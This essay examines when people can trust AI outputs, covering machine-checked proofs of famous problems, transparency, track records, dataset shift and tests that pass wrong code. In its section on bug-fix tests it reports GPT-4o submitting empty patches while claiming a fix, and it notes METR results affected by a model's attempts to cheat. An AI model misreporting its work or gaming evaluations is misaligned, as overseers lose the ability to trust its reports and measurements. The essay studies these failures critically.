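In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and confirm each step. He was writing about the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976, roughly as follows:

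1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries.
2. That map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of countries.
3. But a map with any of these arrangements can't be the smallest that needs five colours. Mathematicians could shrink it, colour the smaller map with four colours and turn the result into a colouring of the original.
4. So no map needs five colours.

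A computer confirmed step 3 for each arrangement. This took more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat the work by hand.

Tymoczko's best argument is that people who can survey a proof don't have to take anyone's word for it. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon who proves many theorems in the usual way, then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long to write down. The other Martians trust him, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in their proofs. Tymoczko granted that people have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon. But he thought anyone who accepts the four colour theorem relies partly on evidence about a machine, as a physicist relies on evidence about an instrument.

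The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people find out whether a proof is correct, and has nothing to do with what makes it a proof. Mathematicians can therefore adopt new ways of checking without changing what they mean by "proof". Before AI systems wrote any proofs, mathematicians had already accepted some that no individual could survey. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its proof takes up thousands of pages by many people.

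Teller seems right about what a proof is. Tymoczko's point about trust still holds, because a reader who can't survey a proof needs evidence about whoever or whatever checked it.

### Following the system

The transparency view holds that people should trust an output only if they can see how the system reached it. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three things they might want to know: how the algorithm works overall, how the code carries it out, and what happened in a particular run.

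The best argument for transparency is that knowing what a system relies on helps people predict where it will fail. For example, researchers trained a neural network to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death. Nothing in its accuracy suggested a problem. But they had also trained a simpler model on the same data, made up of rules people could read, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. They decided not to use the network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see.

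The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to understand. She distrusts explanations added to an opaque model afterwards because they must be wrong about some cases. If an explanation matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation instead. Durán and Karin Jongsma make the related objection that the tools for explaining opaque algorithms are usually algorithms too, so users need a reason to trust the tools as well.

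The demand to understand how an AI reached its output is most reasonable for bare predictions, which give people nothing else to examine. Nobody can follow the calculations behind such a prediction or behind Claude's part of the Riemann proof, but people can check the proof without following them.

### Scrutiny by a community

Charles Peirce gave the classic argument for communal scrutiny in 1877. People can settle their opinions by clinging to what they already believe, by obeying an authority or by adopting whatever seems reasonable to them. Peirce thought these methods all fail when people meet others who have settled on different opinions. Scientific investigation does better because the facts are the same for everyone and don't depend on what anyone thinks. If many investigators start from different opinions and end up agreeing, the facts are a likely reason for their agreement.

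Peirce also wrote that reasoning should be like a cable, whose many thin fibres hold together even if some are weak, not a chain, which fails at its weakest link. A long proof is like a chain, but the support for a theorem becomes closer to a cable when a community has rederived it in several ways and used it without running into contradictions.

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a written proof does little by itself to make mathematicians confident in a theorem. They said confidence grows as the author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people simplify it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Most theorems never get this attention, and the three thought that proofs about computer programs never would. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program and returns hours later to the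 message "VERIFIED" and a 20,000-line proof that nobody would want to discuss.

They were right that people don't read such proofs, since hardly anybody has read the 17 million lines of Alpöge's. But they underestimated how much people can trust a proof without reading it. Many people have studied, reused and looked for faults in Lean's kernel and Mathlib's definitions, and every proof that depends on them benefits from that scrutiny.

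### The reception of the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", for example by reaching an infinite speed, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a smooth flow can blow up. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents directed by the company's mathematicians found the solution, and the Lean check gave other mathematicians confidence in it.

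NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes mathematicians' attempts to read a 166-page paper drafted by AI. The AI agents had worked for 88 hours, at a cost NPR puts at $6 million to $10 million. James Maynard, the Oxford mathematician, found it very hard to extract any understanding from the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans", because it doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine and how the ideas connect.

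But few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong. Gómez-Serrano said the Lean code compiled as expected, and so the community seemed to agree the proof was correct. Successful compilation settles only one of Buzzard's four questions about Lean proofs, and the written argument doesn't fully match the code. Mathematicians still accepted the result before they began trying to find out what its ideas were, which is almost the reverse of the order De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described.

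Haste probably made OpenAI's paper harder to read. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge using AI tools, called it terribly written. But he said that he had felt forced to rush out his and Alpöge's preliminary paper, and that it wasn't very well written either, although its introduction contained the main ideas. Gómez-Serrano thought OpenAI's proof could still advance the field after serious rewriting.

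### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Maynard and Terence Tao both signed it, and Tao posted it on his blog. The winners call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight, in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

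第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) reports a more detailed version of this argument from 25 Fields medallists. They accept that AI systems now solve important open problems, but say a famous problem is valuable because solving it usually requires a new idea. Mathematicians then present that idea, discuss it and simplify it until students can learn it, which can take decades. When companies treat problems as a benchmark and rush out their solutions, nobody has time to write the proof up properly, pick out what is new in it or credit earlier work. The medallists also worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems.

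Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. He argues that ideas of understanding and proof have changed before, and that a "village of mathematicians" may be able to interpret what an AI system produces. This addresses the worry that AI proofs are too strange to understand, but AI systems could still produce them faster than people can study them.

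Most of the statement concerns the health of mathematics rather than whether AI proofs are correct. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, had likewise described the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding. The complaint about haste concerns both, because the presentations and discussions that companies skip also help mathematicians find mistakes.

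### Releasing a proof before understanding it

When Alpöge released the Riemann proof in November, he was open about how little of it he had mastered. In his note, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes choosing the general approach, which adapts a method that works for a simpler version of the problem. Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge warned in a footnote that his summary of these steps "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, 2026).

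Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford University, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. According to the New York Times report reproduced in Off the Kuff, Conrad supervised the doctorate of Alpöge's rival Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on his own proof for almost 12 years without AI. Masullo released an incomplete draft, which he said wasn't ready for submission, on the same day Alpöge released his proof. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, published by The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal, who also criticised the release. He called it "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account before announcing anything.

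Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge in a blog post on 23 November. The Hindustan Times reports that he borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library of every possible book. In this analogy, Alpöge found the book with the proof and took it off the shelf, but didn't claim to have written it in the traditional sense. Calegari also tells his students that understanding is the goal of mathematics, and he sees the release as the start of that work ("Now the work on RH can begin").

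Conrad and Calegari disagree about what an author owes readers, and neither objection to the release gives a reason to think the proof is wrong. Calegari has the better case here, because Alpöge admitted what he didn't understand and released code that other people could check within a day. Conrad's rule would have been the right one if Alpöge had released an equally obscure proof in English, because readers would have had no practical way to check it and no author who could answer their questions.

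### Proof digestion

Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for the work that remains after somebody has found and verified a proof. People work out which ideas make the proof succeed, remove what it doesn't need, connect it to other results and explain it so that others can use it.

Human mathematicians looking for a proof also learn, without trying to, which approaches fail and why, and which steps are technicalities. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Tao calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a transcript of one of his talks, Tao warns that AI systems can achieve the stated goal, a verified proof, without achieving the unstated ones, such as citing the work it draws on and learning from failed attempts.

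Mathematicians can come to understand a long proof quickly. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante. Other researchers who analysed the proof found many familiar ideas, Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). People had toyed with these ideas before but had never put them together.

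But that proof was one of 377 results that OpenAI released at once. If each took three weeks to digest, a single group would need almost 22 years for all of them.

The Riemann proof will probably take longer to understand than Radziwiłł's few weeks. Anthropic's shorter versions make it easier to study, but nothing in a 76,000-line program marks which lines contain the main idea. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that some Fields medallists are starting to understand the argument. Tao said early on that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, although he has also noted that they at least have a human author to consult.

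### Errors that expert readers missed

People who understand an output, or think they do, can still miss what is wrong with it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem that was short enough for any mathematician to survey, and experts accepted it for eleven years. Kempe freed up a colour for a country by swapping two colours along a chain of other countries. One case needed two swaps. Each worked on its own, but in 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map on which making both gave two neighbouring countries the same colour.

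Modern mathematicians have made similar mistakes:

- Leading group theorists announced in the early 1980s that the classification of finite simple groups was complete. One part depended on an unfinished manuscript, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with a proof of more than 1,000 pages.
- Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, published a theorem with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998, but Voevodsky didn't accept that the theorem was false until 2013. He came to think that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know. He turned to proof assistants partly for this reason.

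Programmers also miss errors in work they have scrutinised. Jon Bentley's popular book *Programming Pearls* (1986) contained a short program for searching a sorted list, with an argument that it was correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that it fails on very large lists, as did a similar program that had been in Java's standard library for about nine years. The program finds the middle of a range by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. In Java an ordinary whole number can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If the ends are at positions 1.2 billion and 1.4 billion, their sum is too large, so it becomes a negative number and the search fails. Many people had read and understood those few lines, but they thought of numbers as mathematicians do, without an upper limit.

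Scrutiny works much faster when experts expect an error and many of them look for it. Michael Atiyah, another Fields medallist, presented a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2018. Within the week, The Aperiodical reported that it wasn't a proof, because it relied on a function with properties that many readers concluded no function can have. Elwes (2008) noted in *RH ≠ NP* that Xian-Jin Li's claimed proof of July 2008 had also failed within days.

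How long an output has been public is poor evidence that it is correct. The number of competent people who tried to break it matters more, as does whether they would probably have succeeded if it were wrong, which is Mayo's standard for a severe test. AI-written arguments may be especially hard for readers to check. OpenAI's summary of a talk by Tao reports his concern that AI can produce arguments that look polished but hide the weak step.

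### Errors that understanding exposed

Understanding how a program works has also helped people catch errors that tests missed, as it did with the pneumonia network. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found another case in a program that recognised horses in photographs. It scored well on test photos, but when they mapped which parts of each image had influenced its decision, the map highlighted a copyright notice in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photos in the collection. The program no longer recognised the horse in a photo once the researchers removed the notice, and it labelled a sports car a horse when they pasted the notice onto the car's picture.

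Ordinary testing couldn't have found that the program depended on the notice, because the test photos came from the same collection and carried the same notice. The map alone couldn't have proved it either, since the map came from another algorithm that might have been misleading. But the map suggested what to change in the photos, and changing them confirmed the dependence.

### Evidence or a separate good

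How much understanding an output adds to the evidence that it is correct therefore depends on how much other checks could have missed. For the Riemann Hypothesis, they are unlikely to have missed an error, because several kernels accepted the proof and experts vetted the statement. Human readers, like those who accepted Kempe's flawed proof, pass false proofs much more often, so someone who now spends a year mastering the argument will make the theorem hardly any more certain. A horse classifier or a pneumonia model has no comparable check, and its test data may share the faults of its training data. Understanding what such a model relies on can be the best evidence available.

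Understanding can be worth having even when it adds little evidence. Almost nobody doubted the Riemann Hypothesis before November, so learning that it was true changed few minds. Maynard told the New York Times that mathematicians had wanted to know why it was true. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the Navier–Stokes equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft, and the bare fact that the equations can blow up doesn't provide that insight.

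A stricter rule circulates online under Tao's name, though the attribution is unconfirmed. According to the forum comment *Tao's Rule of Thumb (which applies very well to software)*, a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a machine has verified it. The commenter compares this with chess, where players accept a computer's judgement of a position without being able to say why it is right. He also thinks an unexplained counterexample is useful because it stops people wasting time on a false claim. The rule is sensible as long as "incomplete" means that mathematicians still have work to do, not that the theorem might be false.

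### Reading the dose program

A programmer who read the dose program's forty lines would see that it has a separate branch for patients under 3 kg. The programmer might only feel that the code makes sense, and could test this by predicting the dose at several weights before running it. A wrong prediction would mean that either the code or the programmer's understanding of it needs rechecking.

If the AI system chose each dose directly, there would be no program to read. Doctors would have to find out what influenced each dose, or rely on other evidence that the doses were right.

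A specialist in newborn medicine should also read the dosing table. If it gives everyone the same dose per kilogram, the specialist would ask why the smallest babies don't get a different one.

The hospital could then publish the program and the table and ask pharmacists elsewhere to look for a patient whom either would harm. It should record who examined which parts. If twenty pharmacists study the maximum dose and none of them looks at the branch for patients under 3 kg, their approval is no evidence that the program is safe for a 2 kg baby.

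## How far past success can be extended to new cases

People who think an output only has to work and people who think it needs a reliable process both rely heavily on past successes to draw conclusions about cases they haven't seen. Statisticians can calculate how much a record with no failures supports, provided that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones and that somebody would have noticed a failure. Either condition can easily be false for AI outputs.

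### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they keep therefore satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent trials with no failures, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

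For the dose program's 1,000 patients, the limit is 0.3%, so up to about 30 of the next 10,000 patients of the same kind could still get a wrong dose. If one patient in 500 weighs less than 3 kg, the program's actual failure rate is 0.2%, which is within the limit. The chance of having no patients that small among the hospital's 1,000 is then about 14% (0.998^1,000), so its clean record would not be surprising.

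The limit no longer applies once the hospital moves the program to its newborn ward. If half the babies there weigh less than 3 kg, the program gets half the doses wrong, an error rate more than 160 times the limit. The calculation of the limit was correct, but it covered only patients on the old ward.

### Testing for rare failures

Even when conditions stay the same, a clean record is weak evidence about rare failures. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how much testing self-driving cars would need. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no more dangerous, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. With one death, the company would need about 435 million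 miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reported about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. A large fleet can therefore reach the distances in the RAND report, but only by carrying the public, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could show before release. Injuries are much easier to study. About 77 are reported per 100 million miles of human driving, so 4 million injury-free miles would be enough for the same comparison.

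Aircraft software has to meet a stricter standard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would need 114 years.

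Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same pattern in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

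Littlewood and Strigini also show that a clean record is weak evidence for someone who starts with no opinion about a program. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance that the program will run for another 1,000 without failing, and a 10% chance that it will run for another 9,000. Similarly, if a method for producing programs has succeeded n times out of n, its expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An AI system that had written ten correct dose programs out of ten would have an expected chance of 11/12, or about 92%, of getting the next one right. This assumes that the next program is like the previous ten, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

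These limits don't apply equally to every output. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day in use and testers can run it ten times a second, it would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the aircraft standard. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but say the question then becomes whether people can trust the test setup and its "oracle", the method that decides whether each answer is right. The oracle for a dose program is a table, but for a language model's legal advice it may be a lawyer, who can't read a billion answers.

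Other evidence can also make a clean record worth more. Suppose any fault in the dose program would affect one patient in 500, and a programmer's reading of the code makes the hospital 90% sure that there are no faults. After 1,000 correct doses, the hospital can be more than 98% sure that there are none, though most of that confidence came from the reading.

### Changed conditions

The newborn ward is an extreme case of dataset shift, in which a system does worse because the data it receives in use differ from the data its developers used. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several ways this can happen to a medical system that stays in the same place. A hospital may replace its record-keeping software, so that the same information reaches the model in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring different diseases. A celebrity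 may announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more patients to come in and ask about it.

Computational reliabilists can't avoid this problem by appealing to a process's propensity to be right, because that propensity can differ between the old ward and the new one.

### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known example of past results not carrying over to new patients is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic supplied the model with the patient-record software it sells to many American hospitals, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the developer's data. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients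 with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. If so, a hospital couldn't use Epic's own figures to judge how well the model would work there until it had tuned the model. The Michigan hospital also had to switch off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed its patients so much that the model was raising false alarms.

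Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In 2024 another Michigan team found that the original model did much worse when only its early predictions were counted. Its AUC was 0.87 over whole hospital stays, but 0.62 for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis and 0.53 for those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Much of its apparent success therefore came when doctors had less need of a warning.

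### Changed models

Developers often respond to dataset shift by updating the model, but this makes the old record weaker evidence of how the model will perform, because that record belongs to a different version. Hatherley notes that even small changes to the training data or its order can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

Suppose the old version of a diagnostic system diagnoses 900 of 1,000 test patients correctly and the new version 930. The new version may still misdiagnose 50 of the patients the old one got right, if it correctly diagnoses 80 of the 100 the old one got wrong. Researchers call the share of previously correct answers that stay correct the compatibility score, which here is 850/900, or about 94%. A doctor who learned when to trust the old version has no warning of the 50 new errors. In research that Hatherley cites, teams of people and AI did markedly worse after an update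 until the users adjusted.

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for the underlying difficulty, which occurs when experts can't say, even after inspecting a model, why its current version answers an input differently from an earlier version. Explanations of the current model don't help, because they leave out the earlier one. Developers could publish an "update card" listing what has changed, but this would describe the model's overall performance rather than its answer for a particular patient. They could also aim for high compatibility scores.

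Human experts also change their advice, often without saying why. But Hatherley points out that a doctor can ask a colleague what changed, and that one updated system may affect millions of decisions at once. Both points are reasonable, but a hospital can test an update without explaining it. It can run both versions on the same patients and have a doctor examine every case where they disagree. In the example above, there would be at least 130 such cases (the 50 new errors and the 80 corrections), far fewer than 1,000.

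The same model can also perform differently when the software around it changes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, in one software setup and 62.7% in the benchmark's standard setup. A user who builds different software around the model can't count on either figure.

### Failures that nobody sees

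The rule of three also assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction d of failures, the upper limit on p rises to about 3/(dn). If the staff who used the dose program would have noticed one wrong dose in ten, their clean record over 1,000 patients shows only that the failure rate is below about 3%, and if they would have noticed none, the record sets no upper limit on the failure rate.

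Some failures are discovered too late to appear in an AI system's early record. When a system classifies a mole as suspicious, a doctor removes it and a laboratory soon finds out whether the system was right. When the system classifies a mole as benign, the patient goes home, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for years, perhaps at another hospital. In its first year, the system will therefore have many known false alarms and few known misses, even if it has missed many cancers.

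Sometimes people see results only for the outputs they accepted. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to choose 600 borrowers from 1,000 applicants, and 570 of them, or 95%, repay. The bank never learns whether 100 or 380 of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. Acting on a correct warning can even make it look like a mistake. If doctors treat an infection because of an alert and the patient never develops sepsis, the hospital may count the alert as false.

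### How the bar changes the verdict

The same record of success can justify trusting a system at one required success rate but not at a higher one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a system's time horizon, which is the task length at which its predicted chance of success drops to a given level. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. The 50% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model METR added in May 2026, was at least 16 hours, though METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

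METR fits a curve through each system's results. A curve of the same form through these two points would put the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes. This figure is only a rough illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The figure still shows how quickly the horizon shortens as the required success rate rises. A 50% success rate may be enough for a programmer who can recognise a bad answer and try again, but someone who will act on the answer without checking it needs a much higher rate.

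A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which group a task belongs to can do much better than the 50% average.

According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, agents used inside OpenAI now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents, which could explain part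 of the increase.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam concludes from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks. He also reads Mythos's 80% horizon as 4 hours, not 3.

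The comparison is slightly unfair to METR because it times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that someone who knows the work well might be up to ten times faster. But that would explain only part of the gap, because horizons projected from a general index of AI ability are 33 times longer than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times longer than his figure for Google. METR also says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. A manager deciding what to assign to an agent should therefore give more weight to the agent's record on similar work in the same company.

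METR's own measurements have also become harder to interpret. Its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Monitoring, staged use and recalibration

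People who rely on track records might reply that they can introduce an output gradually, watch how it performs and correct it when conditions change. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) mention a version of this in which regulators set looser requirements for a system early in its life and openly treat the decision as one about acceptable risk.

Recalibration corrects a model whose scores have become too high or too low. If only 10% of the patients it scores at 20% risk actually fall ill, the hospital can relabel 20% as 10%. This is easy and often worthwhile, but it keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't change the AUC. After recalibration, the Epic model would still have had an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan. To get a better ranking, a hospital has to retrain or replace the model, and the new version will have only a short record.

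Monitoring can reveal a shift that nobody predicted, as it did when the pandemic set off the sepsis alerts. It works best when failures are frequent and show up quickly. If staff notice one wrong dose in ten, an average of ten patients will have received a wrong dose by the time anyone raises the alarm. Hospitals can detect more errors by checking a random sample of outputs, including ones that look fine, against an independent source. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants its system rejects, accepting some losses to find out how many good borrowers it turns away. Whether it is acceptable to learn from failures depends on how much harm each one does.

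Staged use limits the harm while people build up a record under the new conditions. On the newborn ward, a pharmacist could calculate each dose independently and compare it with the program's before a nurse gives it. The first baby under 3 kg would expose the fault. If the program had no such fault and got the doses right for the first 30 babies, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 10% on its failure rate on that ward. After 300 babies without an error, the bound would be about 1%. The pharmacist would have to check 300,000 doses to rule out a failure that affects more than one baby in 100,000.

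## Whether passing tests written by people shows that an output is correct

A track record includes only the failures that somebody notices. For code and mathematics, people usually look for failures with a test or an answer key that someone else wrote. Several recent studies more carefully examined outputs that had passed such tests, and audits of well-known benchmarks examined the tests themselves. They found many wrong outputs that passed and many tests that would reject a correct one.

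### Bug fixes that passed the project's tests

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, started from 212 changes that programmers had made to eight open-source C projects. Of these, 187 fixed bugs and 25 added small features. The changes were short, and the median bug fix was four lines. The researchers gave three language models the old code and the programmer's description of each change, and each model had one attempt at making it. The models were GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and two smaller ones that ran on a laptop, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder.

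Seven of the projects have test suites, which the researchers could run on 143 of GPT-4o's patches (changes to the code). Of these, 124 (87%) passed. Two doctoral students also inspected every patch by hand, comparing it with the programmer's version and tracing what it would do with an input that triggered the bug. Working independently, they agreed on every patch and judged only 69 of GPT-4o's 212 patches (33%) correct.

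Chong and colleagues don't report how many of the 124 passing patches were correct, but their counts for each project put an upper limit on that number. The last column below is based on the assumption that as many correct patches as possible passed.

| Project | GPT-4o patches that passed the tests | GPT-4o patches the students judged correct | Fewest passing patches that can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
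| FFmpeg | 56 | 10 of 75 | 46 |
| wolfSSL | 17 | 3 of 22 | 14 |
| Collections-C | 16 | 12 of 20 | 4 |
| jansson | 15 | 12 of 20 | 3 |
| libhl | 13 | 11 of 20 | 2 |
| Bison | 5 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| packcc | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| Total | 124 | 60 of 186 | 69 |

So at least 69 of the 124 passes, or 56%, were false passes. Nearly all of these came from two large projects, FFmpeg and wolfSSL. On FFmpeg, every GPT-4o patch the researchers could test passed, but at least four in five were wrong.

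The tests missed so much because programmers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. If no test triggers the bug, the program passes both before and after the fix. GPT-4o returned 15 patches that changed nothing, some with a claim that the problem was fixed, and patches like these can pass a suite that lacks the relevant test. In the formula for a passed check, the false-pass rate for a bug that no test triggers is 100%.

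The students may have made mistakes too. They judged ten Bison patches correct, but only five passed the tests and four of the Bison changes had no test suite to run. At least one patch they approved must therefore have failed the tests or not compiled. The models are also old or small, and a current model would write fewer wrong patches. But the tests would still be missing, so any wrong patch it wrote for one of these bugs could still go undetected.

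### Patches that maintainers would turn down

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, avoids this gap. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem has at least one test that fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, and others that check that nothing else has broken. The model doesn't see any of these tests.

To find out what passing this benchmark shows, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

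The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, which their projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The benchmark's scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the scores based on the maintainers' decisions.

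A maintainer may reject a patch that is correct. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, but others were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR's *Research Update* (2025) separates these failures for a much smaller sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects and passed the programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to use, including four that had passed every test. Three of those four did what the task required. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing patch, compared with 1.3 hours to do the average task from scratch.

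Four patches are too few to give a rate, but they show why "half of passing patches" shouldn't be read as "half are wrong". Someone who wants to run a script once can ignore the documentation, but for someone who has to maintain the code for ten years, documentation is part of the specification, and the tests didn't cover it.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't do better. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer normally revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, though they knew that an automatic grader had passed the patches.

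### Research that ran but did not answer the question

Nobody can write a test in advance for an open research question, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used expert graders instead. The study took its questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics processors for its experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

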